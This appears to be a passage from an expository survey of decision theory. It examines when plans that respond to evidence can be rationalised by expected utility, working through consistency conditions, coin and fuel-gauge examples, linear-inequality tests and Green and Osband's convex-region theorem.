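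The note does not describe the counterexample, but we can construct one for Theorem 2. An agent watches someone toss a fair coin for ever. She would go to the opera as long as every toss has landed heads, and stay at home once any toss has landed tails. Her plan is consistent. Before the first tails, her action after another heads differs from her action after tails, so the consistency condition does not apply. After the first tails, she would stay at home both now and after the next toss, which satisfies the condition.

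With a fair coin, tails will eventually come up with probability 1. Whichever toss is the first to land tails, she would rather be at home. Averaging over these cases makes home better before the first toss, but she plans to go to the opera. So no utility function that is bounded above can rationalise her plan with this prior.

The plan satisfies the consistency condition because the set of cases is infinite. If she were going to see only 1,000 tosses, she might see 1,000 heads in a row, and a large enough difference in utility between the opera and home in that one case could outweigh all the others. If the tosses never end, the corresponding case is heads for ever, which has probability zero, so its utility makes no difference.

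The construction fails at the last step. Home starts at −1. Its values after one, two and three heads are −3, −7.5 and −16.75, because it has to fall after each heads to balance its rise after tails. The probability of such a run halves each time, while the value of home more than doubles, so their product goes from −1 to −1.5, −1.875 and about −2.09, and approaches −7/3. In the limit, the run of heads has probability zero and this contribution disappears. The limiting utilities therefore make home worth 4/3 at the start instead of −1. The opera is still worth 0, so she should stay at home.

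Green and Park use the martingale convergence theorem here. It guarantees that the values approach a limit with probability 1, but not that the average of the limits equals the starting value. That equality requires a further condition, such as a lower bound on the values.

The same plan is rationalisable with a different prior. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and 1/2 to it having two heads. Let the opera be worth 1 if the coin lands heads for ever and 0 otherwise, and let home be worth 0 if it lands heads for ever and 1/2 otherwise. Before the first toss, the expected value of the opera is 1/2 and that of home is 1/4. Each heads makes the two-headed coin more likely, which favours the opera. After the first tails, the opera is worth 0 and home 1/2. She can keep choosing the opera until then because this prior gives endless heads a positive probability.

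Thus the freedom to use any prior, which holds on every finite tree, does not extend to endless observation.

### Building the prior from the plan

Borhani and Green replace the faulty argument with one that constructs the prior and the utilities together. They consider only plans with a single action at each evidential state. They show that such a plan is rationalisable if and only if it satisfies immediate-dominance consistency, both in finite trees (Proposition 2) and in endless ones (Proposition 3).

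The method is easiest to follow on a finite tree. For every evidential state and every action that the plan does not choose there, it adds one state of the world to make the planned action beat that rival. Each added state of the world has a path that runs through the evidential state to the end of the tree. From the evidential state onwards, the path visits only evidential states where the plan avoids the rival. Immediate-dominance consistency guarantees that such a path exists, because if the plan chose the rival after every possible next observation, it would have to choose it now. In the added state of the world, an action has utility 1 if the plan chooses it at that evidential state or later on the path, and utility 0 otherwise.

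The opera-goer who plans opera, home, concert has three evidential states and two rivals at each, which gives six states of the world. The weights are powers of three, and their total is 364:

| Evidential state | Rival | Announcement | Weight | Opera | Home | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Home | 2 | 243 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start | Concert | 1 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After 1 | Opera | 1 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
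| After 1 | Concert | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After 2 | Opera | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After 2 | Home | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The planned action scores highest each time. At the start, the opera scores 243 + 81 = 324, the concert 247 and home 117. After announcement 1, only the second, third and fourth rows are possible, and home scores 117, the opera 81 and the concert 0. After announcement 2, the concert scores 247, the opera 243 and home 0. Dividing by the total weight turns these scores into expected utilities at the start and gives announcement 1 a probability of 117/364, or about 0.32.

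The same reasoning works for any such plan. At an evidential state x, the planned action scores 1 and a given rival scores 0 in the row for x and that rival. The planned action also scores 1 in every other row for x, and in every row for an earlier evidential state whose path passes through x, so the rival can at best tie there. The rival can score higher only in rows for evidential states later than x. These rows have smaller weights, and each weight in the list is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the later rows cannot reverse the result.

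If the observations never end, each path is an endless sequence and the list of states may be infinite. Because the weights shrink by a factor of three each time, they still have a finite total, and each is greater than the sum of those after it. Unlike the fair-coin prior, the agent's prior then gives positive probability to particular endless sequences. In the coin example, the row for the start and the rival "home" requires a path that never reaches a point where she would stay home. The only such path is heads for ever, so the method produces an agent who thinks this might happen.

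All the utilities are 0 or 1, so they are bounded above and below. Borhani and Green think this is more than a convenience. If beliefs and utilities are separate parts of an agent's mind, her utility function should give her a preference when combined with any beliefs, not only the ones she holds. Without bounds, some beliefs would make expected utility infinite or undefined, as in the St Petersburg paradox.

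Proposition 3 also allows an infinite list of possible next observations, as long as we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. In Borhani and Green's example, a chemist holds a Geiger counter near a slightly radioactive sample for an hour, and the number of clicks could be any whole number from zero up, though they admit that a real counter has a maximum reading. Their result does not cover plans with ties or measurements that can take any real value. Since it covers every consistent single-action plan, any counterexample to Theorem 3 must involve ties.

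The beliefs this method produces may be very unlike those we would expect the agent to hold. Borhani and Green describe someone betting on whether a coin favours heads. She bets on heads whenever more than half of the tosses so far have landed heads, and against it otherwise. The obvious explanation is that she thinks someone picked the coin at random from two, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. Those beliefs give every individual infinite sequence of tosses probability zero. The prior in Proposition 3 also rationalises her bets, but it puts all its probability on a list of such sequences.

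## Plans whose evidence does not form a tree

Green and Park showed that a plan on a finite tree can be rationalised by a utility function if and only if it satisfies immediate-dominance consistency. This result does not extend to plans whose evidential states do not form a tree. In an example from Borhani and Green, a chemist can weigh a jar of an unknown compound and then analyse its contents, or analyse the contents first, and she ends up knowing the same things either way. If her plan covers both orders, its evidential states do not form a tree, because she can reach the same state by two routes. Without a tree, some rationalisable plans violate the consistency condition, and some plans that satisfy it cannot be rationalised.

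### Evidence as an ordering

For Borhani and Green, an evidential state is something an observer could record, such as a data set. They do not start from a list of possible states of the world, because they think a theory of observable choice should not take as given what exists only in the agent's mind. They start from a relation between evidential states. One state is *at least as specific as* another if its evidence establishes everything that the other's does. Two states are *incompatible* if no evidential state is at least as specific as both. Three conditions govern the relation:

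1. It is a partial order. If x is at least as specific as y, and y as z, then x is at least as specific as z, and two different states cannot each be at least as specific as the other.
2. Every evidential state is at least as specific as the starting one.
3. If x is not at least as specific as z, then some evidential state is at least as specific as x and incompatible with z.

The third condition means that if the agent's evidence does not already establish z, she could still find out that z is false.

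In one case, two coins have landed, and the agent hears only reports of the form "at least m heads and at least n tails". She can be in six evidential states: she has heard nothing, she has heard "at least one heads", she has heard "at least one tails", or she knows the whole result, which is two heads, two tails or one of each. These states do not form a tree, because "one of each" is more specific than both "at least one heads" and "at least one tails", and she can reach it through either.

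The messages do not form a *Boolean algebra* either. Most theories in Savage's tradition assume that evidence does, so that negating a piece of evidence, or joining two pieces with "or", always gives another possible piece of evidence. Here, she cannot receive a message that the coins landed the same way, although this is both the negation of "one of each" and equivalent to "two heads or two tails".

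We can still calculate expected utilities. We call the most specific evidential states *final*. There are three in this case, and every other evidential state corresponds to the set of final states it leaves open. For example, "at least one heads" leaves open "two heads" and "one of each". Borhani and Green prove that this correspondence holds in every finite structure. More specific evidence corresponds to a smaller set, and incompatible evidential states correspond to sets with no members in common. The agent can therefore assign a probability to each final state and a utility to each action in that state, and condition on the set that her evidence leaves open.

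### A rationalisable plan that fails the test

Borhani and Green give an example in which three final states have probabilities of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. We can read it as a bet on the two coins. Two heads and two tails each have probability 2/7, and one of each has probability 3/7. Action a is a bet that the coins match and action b is a bet that they differ, and a winning bet is worth 1:

| What the agent has heard | a: the coins match | b: the coins differ |
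|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| At least one heads | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| At least one tails | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Two heads | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 0 | 1 |
| Two tails | 1 | 0 |

She would choose a now, but b after either of the two messages that can come next. This is the odd opera-goer's pattern. It violates immediate-dominance consistency, but these utilities rationalise it.

On a tree, we showed that the pattern was impossible by averaging over the next observations. If we try that here, we count one case twice. After each message, b is better than a by 1/5, and each message has probability 5/7, so the two together seem to put b ahead by 2/7. But both messages leave open "one of each", the only case in which b wins, so the total includes that case's 3/7 twice. Subtracting the extra 3/7 gives −1/7, the true difference at the start.

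The sure-thing principle needs cases that exclude one another. Savage's businessman can go from "buy if the Republican wins" and "buy if the Democrat wins" to simply buying because only one of them can win. The cases must also cover every possibility. Borhani and Green describe a hypothetical chemical experiment that meets neither condition. The sample is a compound of germanium, arsenic or antimony, and the possible results are "germanium", "antimony" and "a pentoxide of arsenic or antimony". Antimony pentoxide would fit both the second and third results, and an arsenic compound other than the pentoxide would fit none.

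### A plan that passes the test but has no rationalisation

Borhani and Green's example of the opposite failure divides the same final states in two ways, which lead to opposite rankings of actions b and c. This can be illustrated with a tossed penny and a tossed dime, which the agent can look at in either order. She plans to choose b if she has seen only the penny and c if she has seen only the dime, however the coin landed. If she has seen both, she chooses b if they match and c if they differ. Before seeing either coin, she would choose a third action, a.

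This plan satisfies immediate-dominance consistency. Four evidential states can immediately follow the start, one for each side of each coin. The plan assigns b to two of them and c to the other two, so the condition does not restrict her choice at the start. After she has seen one coin, the next observation can lead to either b or c, so the condition does not restrict her choice there either.

No utility function can rationalise the plan. She prefers b to c whether the penny shows heads or tails, and it must show exactly one of them, so she must prefer b to c now. The same reasoning about the dime implies that she must prefer c to b now, which is a contradiction. Changing her action at the start would not remove the contradiction, because the reasoning does not involve that action.

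### Partition dominance and bilateral dominance

*Partition dominance* corrects both problems with the original condition. It applies only to cases that exclude one another, and it applies to every such division of the possibilities, whether or not the cases come immediately next:

if x₁, …, xₖ are incompatible with one another and together cover exactly the final states that z leaves open, and ζ(xᵢ) = a for every i, then ζ(z) = a.

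The bet on matching coins satisfies this condition, since "at least one heads" and "at least one tails" can both be true. The penny-and-dime plan violates it, because looking at the penny requires b at the start and looking at the dime requires c. On a finite tree, partition dominance is equivalent to immediate-dominance consistency.

Partition dominance can still miss a conflict if no single evidential state covers the possibilities in question. Suppose that the toss may be cancelled, and that the agent would choose a if it were. The two penny results no longer cover everything that could happen, so partition dominance does not require b at the start, and it does not require c either. But the penny results together still cover the same four final states as the dime results do, and she cannot prefer both b to c and c to b over those four. *Bilateral dominance* excludes this plan:

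if two collections of evidential states cover the same final states, the members of each collection are incompatible with one another, and the plan assigns a throughout one collection and b throughout the other, then a = b.

Partition dominance is the special case in which one of the collections contains only z. Every rationalisable plan satisfies both conditions, because expected utilities add up over mutually exclusive cases.

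Borhani and Green show that even bilateral dominance is not enough. Their example has four actions, a₁ to a₄, and four final states, which we can number 1 to 4 and arrange in a circle. The agent chooses a₁ in state 1, a₂ in state 2, and so on. She may also receive evidence that leaves two neighbouring states open:

| Evidence | Planned action |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | a₁ |
| 3 or 4 | a₂ |
| 4 or 1 | a₃ |
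| 1 or 2 | a₄ |

At the start she can choose any of the four. Bilateral dominance cannot exclude this plan, because no two different collections of the required kind cover the same final states. For example, "2 or 3" and "1" are incompatible and both lead to a₁, but no other collection with a single planned action covers exactly 1, 2 and 3.

Comparing neighbouring actions shows why the plan has no rationalisation. Each difference in utility below is multiplied by the probability of the state where it occurs. In state 2, a₂ is better than a₁ by some amount L₂. Given "2 or 3", she prefers a₁ to a₂, so a₁ must be better than a₂ in state 3 by more than L₂. Since a₃ is better than a₁ in state 3, its advantage over a₂ there, L₃, must also be larger than L₂. The same argument shows that L₄ is larger than L₃, L₁ is larger than L₄, and L₂ is larger than L₁, so L₂ would have to be larger than itself.

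### An exact test for finite plans

Borhani and Green reach the same contradiction by adding inequalities, but they do not turn the method into a general test. We can derive one for any finite plan with a single action at each evidential state, provided that utility can be any function of the final state.

Write L(x) for the set of final states that x leaves open, and let

q(a, w) = P(w) u(a, w)

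for each action a and final state w. As on a tree, choices depend only on these products. For the planned action to be strictly best at every evidential state, we need

Σ [q(ζ(x), w) − q(a, w)] > 0, summing over w in L(x),

for every x and every action a other than ζ(x). These are linear inequalities in the unknown numbers q.

Whether a finite plan is rationalisable does not depend on the agent's prior, provided it gives every final state positive probability. This holds even when the evidence does not form a tree, because we can turn any solution into utilities by dividing it by those probabilities. Describing the world in more detail makes no difference either, since we can add up the products of probability and utility within each final state.

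We can use Gordan's theorem, a *theorem of the alternative* from linear algebra, to find out when the inequalities have no solution. For a finite set of inequalities of this kind, either some numbers satisfy them all, or we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative weights, not all zero, and add them so that every unknown cancels. Both cannot be true, because a weighted sum of positive numbers is positive, and cancelling would make it zero. The harder part of the theorem is that at least one must be true.

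Let λ(x, a) be the weight on the comparison at x between the planned action and a. The unknowns cancel if, for every action c and final state w,

Σ λ(x, a), over all x with w in L(x) and ζ(x) = c, and all a ≠ c,

equals

Σ λ(x, c), over all x with w in L(x) and ζ(x) ≠ c.

Each comparison counts as a win for the planned action and a loss for the alternative in every final state that x leaves open. The upper sum counts c's wins in w, and the lower sum counts its losses. Since each unknown enters an inequality with a coefficient of 1, −1 or 0, we can take the weights to be whole numbers. So a finite plan is rationalisable if and only if there is no list of its comparisons, with repeats allowed, in which every action wins as often as it loses in every final state.

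The list for the odd opera-goer has three comparisons. The opera-goer prefers the opera to home at the start, but prefers home to the opera after each announcement. Whichever opera is on, each action is preferred once and rejected once.

The circular plan needs eight comparisons. At each pair of neighbouring states, we compare the planned action with the next action around the circle. At each final state, we compare the planned action with the one opposite it. Here are the comparisons that apply in each state:

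| Final state | At the two pairs that include it | At the state itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₄ beats a₁; a₃ beats a₄ | a₁ beats a₃ |
| 2 | a₁ beats a₂; a₄ beats a₁ | a₂ beats a₄ |
| 3 | a₂ beats a₃; a₁ beats a₂ | a₃ beats a₁ |
| 4 | a₃ beats a₄; a₂ beats a₃ | a₄ beats a₂ |

In every row, each of three actions wins one comparison and loses one, and the fourth does not appear. If we give each of the eight comparisons a weight of 1, all the unknowns cancel. Bilateral dominance did not detect this contradiction because it compares only two actions at a time, and the contradiction needs a cycle of three.

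The test can also show that a plan is rationalisable without finding its utilities. In the bet on matching coins, let the comparisons at the start, after "at least one heads" and after "at least one tails" have weights r, h and t. If both coins are heads, b wins only in the comparison with weight h, while a wins in the one with weight r and perhaps in another once she knows the result. A balanced list therefore needs h to be at least r. Similarly, the case of two tails needs t to be at least r. If there is one of each, b wins with a total weight of at least h + t, and a wins only with weight r, so r must be at least h + t, and hence at least 2r. This is possible only if all the weights are zero, which the test does not allow, so no balanced list exists and the plan is rationalisable.

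For larger plans, a computer can run the test by linear programming. The circular plan has nine evidential states and four actions, which gives 27 inequalities in 16 unknowns.

### Is expected utility the right standard?

Borhani and Green conclude that expected utility, in the form they test, is better seen as a heuristic criterion than as the definition of rational evidence-based choice. When evidence does not form a tree, expected utility allows a plan that violates immediate-dominance consistency and excludes a plan that satisfies bilateral dominance. If these conditions captured everything that makes a plan reasonable, expected utility would be a special case of rational choice.

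One can reply that the conditions are too weak. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of three suspects is guilty. She would wait for now, search a house if the evidence cleared any one suspect, and arrest the remaining suspect if it cleared two. Her plan resembles the odd opera-goer's, but it satisfies bilateral dominance, because the states in which she would search overlap, each leaving two suspects open, and each arrest is a different action.

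The overlap does no harm here, because each suspect remains open in exactly two of the three cases, so adding up the cases counts every suspect twice. If searching is better than waiting in all three, it must be better now. Borhani and Green (2018), in *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence of cognitive bias*, call a collection of evidential states *balanced* if we can give its members positive weights so that, in almost every state of the world, the weights of the members that leave it open add up to 1. For the detective, each weight is 1/2. The messages "at least one heads" and "at least one tails" are not balanced. Only the first leaves two heads open and only the second leaves two tails open, so each would need a weight of 1. Both leave "one of each" open, so the weights there would add up to 2.

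The sure-thing principle thus extends from exclusive cases to balanced ones. The detective's plan is hard to defend, and its failure counts against bilateral dominance as a full account of consistency, not against expected utility. However, the exact test assumes that advantages in different states can be added up and can offset one another, which a critic of expected utility would dispute, so the test is not independent evidence for expected utility. Someone might accept the argument about the detective, where the same two actions compete in every case, and still reject the eight-part sum for the circular plan.

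Another explanation is that the agent conditions on the wrong event. Borhani and Green point out that "at least one heads" and "at least one tails" each have probability 5/7 in their example. She will hear only one of these two messages, so 5/7 cannot be the probability of hearing each, because the two would add up to more than 1. They call her way of updating naïve. She concludes from a message only that its content is true, like the driver who merely rules out a full tank when her gauge shows "Empty".

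Suppose someone will give her exactly one of the two messages, choosing at random if the coins show one heads and one tails. She then hears "at least one heads" with probability 2/7 + 3/14 = 1/2. After hearing it, her probability for one heads and one tails is (3/14) / (1/2) = 3/7, the same as before, so she continues to bet that the coins match. However the speaker chooses between the messages, she can have good reason to switch to b after at most one of them.

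If she instead chooses the question herself and asks whether there is at least one heads, the answer "yes" has probability 5/7, and 3/5 is the correct posterior for one of each. The same probabilities apply if she asks about tails. The two "yes" answers belong to different experiments, and each experiment also has a possible "no", after which she would bet on a match. Within each experiment, her plan satisfies immediate-dominance consistency.

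Naïve conditioning can also lead the exact test to reject a sound plan. In the fuel-gauge paper, Borhani and Green add a third reading, which we can call "Half", that appears only when the tank is half full. The tank is half full with probability 0.6, and nearly empty or nearly full with probability 0.2 each. A bet that it is half full wins 10 if correct and loses 10 otherwise, so it is worth 2 before the driver looks at the gauge. The probability that the tank is half full and the gauge shows "Half" is 0.4. The probability that it is half full and the gauge shows "Empty" is 0.1, and the same is true for "Full".

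After "Empty", the probability that the tank is half full is 0.1 / 0.3, or 1/3, so she declines the bet. She also declines after "Full", but she accepts at the start and after "Half". This is what a careful Bayesian should do. But if we treat "Empty" as meaning only "not nearly full", no utilities can rationalise the plan, because in each of the three states of the tank, the cases where she chooses an action cancel those where she rejects it.

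The opposite error occurs in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, say door 1, and the host then opens another that does not hide the prize. Borhani and Green report that in early experiments about 90% of subjects initially gave the answers naïve conditioning would predict. Suppose a contestant regards all three doors as equally good at the start, and the two unopened doors as equally good after the host opens either door 2 or door 3. If we condition only on the fact that the prize is not behind the opened door, a prior of 1/3 for each door rationalises this plan. But once the host has opened door 3, door 1 is better than door 3. Since the two were equally good at the start, door 3 must be better than door 1 if the host opens door 2 instead. Under the plan they are equally good in that case, so no sound account of how the host chooses a door can rationalise it.

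Borhani and Green also show when the shortcut gives the right posteriors. If the possible messages exclude one another, it always does. If they overlap but are balanced, it does so only for some ways of choosing the message. If they are not balanced, no way of choosing the message makes the shortcut right after every message. The agent can avoid the problem by including the message in the state, as the careful driver does with her gauge reading. The readings then exclude one another, and because she looks at the gauge only once, her evidential states form a tree. If her utilities may depend on the reading as well as the fuel, immediate-dominance consistency is again the exact test.

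## Utility that depends on the state but not on the evidence

A driver has little reason to care what her fuel gauge shows, except as evidence of how much fuel she has. If we assume that her utilities depend on the fuel and not on the reading, and we know how reliable the gauge is, we can rule out many plans that satisfy immediate-dominance consistency.

In what follows, w is only the part of the state that affects utility, such as the fuel level or a patient's disease, and x is a signal about w. The agent's utility for action a is u(a, w) whichever signal she receives.

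When utility could also depend on the signal, we could choose separate utilities for each signal, and the test didn't depend on the prior. Now the same utilities must account for her choices after every signal, and only her posterior changes from one signal to another. We can therefore treat each evidential state as a point in the space of probabilities. With two states of the world, the point lies on a line from 0 to 1, and with three, it lies in a triangle.

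### Posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8

Suppose a blood test has three equally likely results, low, medium and high. The probability that the patient is ill is 0.2 after a low result, 0.5 after a medium one and 0.8 after a high one. A doctor plans to treat only after a medium result. If a is not treating and b is treating, her plan for the three results, in that order, is a, b, a.

Let D(p) be the expected utility of b minus that of a when the probability of illness is p:

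D(p) = p [u(b, ill) − u(a, ill)] + (1 − p) [u(b, well) − u(a, well)].

D is a straight line in p, so its value at 0.5 is the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8. The plan requires D to be negative at 0.2 and 0.8, which makes it negative at 0.5 too. But the plan requires D(0.5) to be positive, so no utility function strictly rationalises it. The contradiction involves only a and b, so adding other actions would not remove it. If we allow ties, D must be zero everywhere, so treating and not treating are equally good for ill patients and equally good for healthy ones.

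The same plan is easy to rationalise if utility may depend on the test result. Suppose not treating always has utility 0, and treating has utility 3 after a medium result and −1 after the others, whether or not the patient is ill. Each planned action is then strictly best. Before the test, treating has expected utility (−1 + 3 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the doctor would treat. Reducing the 3 to 1 would make her not treat at that point, without changing her later actions. Green and Park's theorem implies that either starting action is possible because her later actions differ.

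We could also rationalise the plan if we did not know how accurate the test was. Perhaps a medium result is the strongest sign of illness, and the posteriors are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. All three choices then fit a utility of 1 for treating an ill patient, −1 for treating a healthy one and 0 for not treating. To show that the plan can't be rationalised, we have to know the posteriors and assume that the doctor doesn't care about the result for its own sake.

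### From averages to convex regions

Immediate-dominance consistency follows from the same kind of averaging. The prior is an average of the posteriors, weighted by the signal probabilities, so an action that is strictly best at every posterior is strictly best at the prior.

When utility depends only on w, we can compare any evidential states whose posteriors we know, even if they come from different tests. The argument therefore does not require one evidential state to come before the others. In the blood-test example, the doctor reaches posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from separate results, none of which leads to another. Under immediate-dominance consistency, we compare an evidential state only with those that can follow it, so we miss the conflict.

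With two states, some utility function of this kind rationalises a plan if no action's posterior lies between two posteriors of another action. We can then order the actions by their posteriors and put a cut-off between each action and the next. For the plan that chooses a, b and c at posteriors 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, let the expected utilities at posterior p be 0, p − 0.35 and 2p − 1. The best action changes from a to b at 0.35 and from b to c at 0.65.

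Green and Osband study the general case, with a finite set of actions, a finite set of states and a record of which action the agent takes at every probability distribution in some convex set, such as all the points in the triangle. They allow ties but require each action that she ever takes to be strictly best at some distribution where she takes it.

An action's *region* is the set of distributions at which she takes it. Apart from the borders, where actions tie, each region must be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If a is at least as good as b at distributions p and q, then it is at least as good at a mixture that gives p weight t and q weight 1 − t, because its advantage there is t times its advantage at p plus (1 − t) times its advantage at q. This holds for every alternative b. Each region also has flat sides, because the distributions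 at which two actions tie are the solutions of a linear equation.

### Why convex regions are not enough

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. A doctor gives drug a when p₃ is above 1/2. Otherwise she gives drug b if disease 1 is more likely than disease 2, and drug c if it is less likely. For each drug, the set of probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃) at which she gives it is convex.

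Drugs a and b must tie along their border, which is the part of the line p₃ = 1/2 where p₁ is greater than p₂. The difference between their expected utilities is linear, so they tie along the whole line. By the same reasoning, a and c tie along the whole line, so b and c do too. Drugs b and c also tie along their border, where p₁ = p₂. A linear function that is zero on two crossing lines is zero everywhere, so b and c must have the same utility for every disease, and neither can be strictly best anywhere.

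In Green and Osband's first example, one side of a's region borders b's region along one half and c's region along the other. This violates a condition they prove, that if two regions share part of a side, they must share the whole side.

We could not detect this problem from a finite set of choices unless some of the probabilities fell exactly on a border. We could let a be worth 0, b be worth 1/2 − p₃ + ε(p₁ − p₂), and c be worth 1/2 − p₃ − ε(p₁ − p₂). If ε is small enough, these utilities fit every recorded choice. They make b and c almost equally good, and we would have to make them exactly equal only if the record were complete.

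A different arrangement produces a contradiction from only a few choices. Let a test have six equally likely results, two for each disease. A weak result raises the probability of its disease to 1/2 and leaves 1/4 for each of the others. A strong result raises it to 2/3 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. By symmetry, the prior is 1/3 for each disease. The doctor plans as follows:

| Disease indicated | After a weak result | After a strong result |
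|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | b |

Before the test, she would choose a fourth action, d. The plan satisfies immediate-dominance consistency because her later actions differ. It is also compatible with convex regions. If we draw a line between the two posteriors at which she chooses a, and do the same for b and c, the three lines do not meet.

The posterior after a weak result is halfway between the prior and the posterior after a strong result for the same disease. For disease 1, she prefers a to c after the weak result and c to a after the strong one. Since the advantage of a over c changes at a constant rate between the prior and the posterior after the strong result, a must be better than c at the prior. Similarly, the results for disease 2 require b to be better than a at the prior, and those for disease 3 require c to be better than b. So at the prior a is better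 than c, c better than b, and b better than a, which is impossible.

Green and Osband's example of this has a small square inside a larger one. A slanted border runs from each corner of the small square to a side of the large one, dividing the space between the squares into four outer regions. All five regions are convex, and neighbouring regions share whole sides. But if the agent could no longer take the central action, her preferences among the four outer actions would have to form a cycle.

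### Green and Osband's theorem

The exact condition concerns the highest expected utility the agent can get at each distribution p:

V(p) = max U_p(a), taking the maximum over all actions a.

With three states, we can picture each action's expected utility as a flat sheet above the triangle of probabilities. V is the surface we see from above. It consists of flat pieces and is convex because it is the maximum of linear functions. Each crease in the surface lies above a border between regions.

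Green and Osband prove that a record is rationalisable if and only if there is a convex surface made of flat pieces, with exactly one piece above each action's region. In their proof, the utility u(a, w) is the height of action a's piece when it is extended to the corner where state w has probability 1.

We can test whether such a surface exists by looking at how its slope changes at each border. The change must be at right angles to the border and point into the region we enter, but its size can be any positive number. If we pass through several regions and return to the first, the slope must return to its original value, so the changes must add up to zero. Once neighbouring regions share whole sides, the record is rationalisable if and only if we can choose sizes that make the changes add up to zero on every closed route. Economists call this kind of requirement an *integrability condition*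 and use a similar one to test whether a consumer's purchases maximise utility.

In the example with the squares, the change in slope at each side of the central square must be twice the change at the next side. Going round all four sides, we find that the first change must be 16 times itself, which is impossible for a positive number. If each border ran straight from a corner of the small square to the matching corner of the large one, the record would be rationalisable. But turning all four borders slightly in the same direction would make rationalisation impossible again. Green and Osband warn that measurement error could therefore lead a researcher to wrongly reject expected utility.

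For a finite plan, we can test the inequalities directly. For every evidential state x and every action a other than ζ(x), we need

Σ P(w | x) [u(ζ(x), w) − u(a, w)] > 0, summing over states w.

As before, these inequalities have no solution exactly when we can give the comparisons non-negative weights, not all zero, so that every unknown cancels. But each win or loss in state w now counts in proportion to P(w | x). For the posteriors 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, we give the comparison at 0.5 a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 1. In the ill state, action a then wins 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and loses 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the totals for the well state also cancel.

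In Green and Osband's medical example, each group of patients with identical findings has its own posterior. The number of inequalities is the number of groups times one less than the number of treatments. Their theorem might reduce the number that need checking, because it may be enough to compare treatments with neighbouring regions, using groups whose probabilities are close to the border between those regions.

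### When does some utility function exist?

If we allow unrestricted ties, some utility function always rationalises a plan, because every action can have utility 0 in every state. A strict rationalisation also always exists if utility may depend on the signal and we record only the choices after a single round of mutually exclusive signals. We can give the planned action utility 1 after its signal and every other action 0. In the remaining cases, the plan has to satisfy a condition. For finite plans with a single action at each evidential state, the conditions for a strict rationalisation are:

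| What utility may depend on | Choices on record | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| State and signal | Every point in an evidence tree, including the start | Immediate-dominance consistency |
| The final state, in the previous section's sense | Evidential states that need not form a tree | No balanced list of comparisons |
| The state only, with known posteriors | Any finite collection of evidential states | No balanced list when each comparison is weighted by the posterior |

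The medical records that Green and Osband hope to use contain the treatment each patient received after an examination, but not what the doctor would have prescribed beforehand. If the doctor's tastes may depend on the findings, no such record can show that she failed to maximise expected utility. The records can show this only if we assume that two patients with the same disease matter to her in the same way, whatever their examinations found, or if we include in w any finding that does matter to her.

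### Known utility and unknown beliefs

Sometimes we know the utilities and want to know whether any beliefs would justify the agent's decisions. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, have in mind people who decide for others, such as fund managers and governments. In their example, a manager chooses between three investments whose values depend on which of two long-run effects global warming has. One is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and the third is worth 0.4 in both. No single probability justifies choosing the third, because at least one of the others has an expected value of 0.5 or more.

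For a fuller test, the manager states a certain amount that she regards as equivalent to each investment. Write c(a) for this amount and v(a, w) for the value of investment a in state w. A single probability distribution fits all of her valuations if and only if there are no weights λ(a), positive or negative, for which

Σ λ(a) c(a) > Σ λ(a) v(a, w) in every state w, summing over investments a.

A positive weight means buying an investment at her valuation, and a negative weight means selling it. The condition therefore excludes any portfolio that costs more than it pays in every state. Suppose she values all three investments at 0.4. Buying one unit of the safe investment and selling half a unit of each of the others costs nothing overall but loses 0.1 in both states.

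She could reply that nobody knows the probabilities. If she is a maxmin agent who considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, each risky investment is worth 0.4 to her. Gilboa and Samuelson show that valuations have a maxmin justification if and only if every losing portfolio of this kind has at least two negative weights. The portfolio above has two, so it does not rule out a maxmin justification of her valuations.

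She can still fail the weaker test. Suppose one investment is worth 0 in the first state and −1 in the second, and another is worth 1 and −2. If she values them at −0.6 and −0.5, she must be using a probability of 0.6 for the second state when she values the first investment and 0.5 when she values the other. A maxmin agent cannot use different probabilities here, because both investments are worth less in the second state and so have the same worst prior.

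Neither test requires the beliefs to be sensible. Gilboa and Samuelson point out that some beliefs would make a pre-emptive strike on Mars the best choice. They suggest that we could exclude some strange beliefs by adding valuations that everyone must accept.

### Known utility and unknown information

An analyst may also know the agent's utilities but not what she has learned. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) suppose that the analyst sees only how often the agent takes each action, such as how often a judge grants bail. They ask which priors are compatible with these frequencies if the agent may have received any information before acting.

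Their answer uses the same convex regions as Green and Osband's theorem, but the known utilities now determine the regions. Each time the agent acts, her posterior must lie in the region for the action she chooses. Her prior must therefore be an average of one posterior from each region, weighted by how often she takes that region's action.

The doctor in our earlier medical test should treat when the probability of illness is above 3/13, or about 0.23. Suppose she treats 60% of her patients. Their average probability of illness must be at least 3/13, and the average for the others must be at most 3/13. Her prior must be at least 0.6 × 3/13, or about 0.14, and at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/13, or about 0.69. If only 10% of patients are ill and she knows this, no information can justify treating 60% of them.

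With more states, we also have to compare actions. In an example from Doval and colleagues, the agent tries to match her action to one of three states and takes each action a third of the time. She should take an action only if its state has a probability of at least 1/3, so every state must have a prior probability of at least 1/9. The probability of state 1 can also exceed that of state 2 by at most 1 when she takes action 1, 0 when she takes action 2, and 1/2 when she takes action 3. The average of these limits is 1/2, so the prior probability of state 1 can exceed that of state 2 by at most 1/2. Doval and colleagues prove that these two kinds of checks are exact for up to three states. With more than three, failing one still rules out a prior, but passing them all may not be enough.

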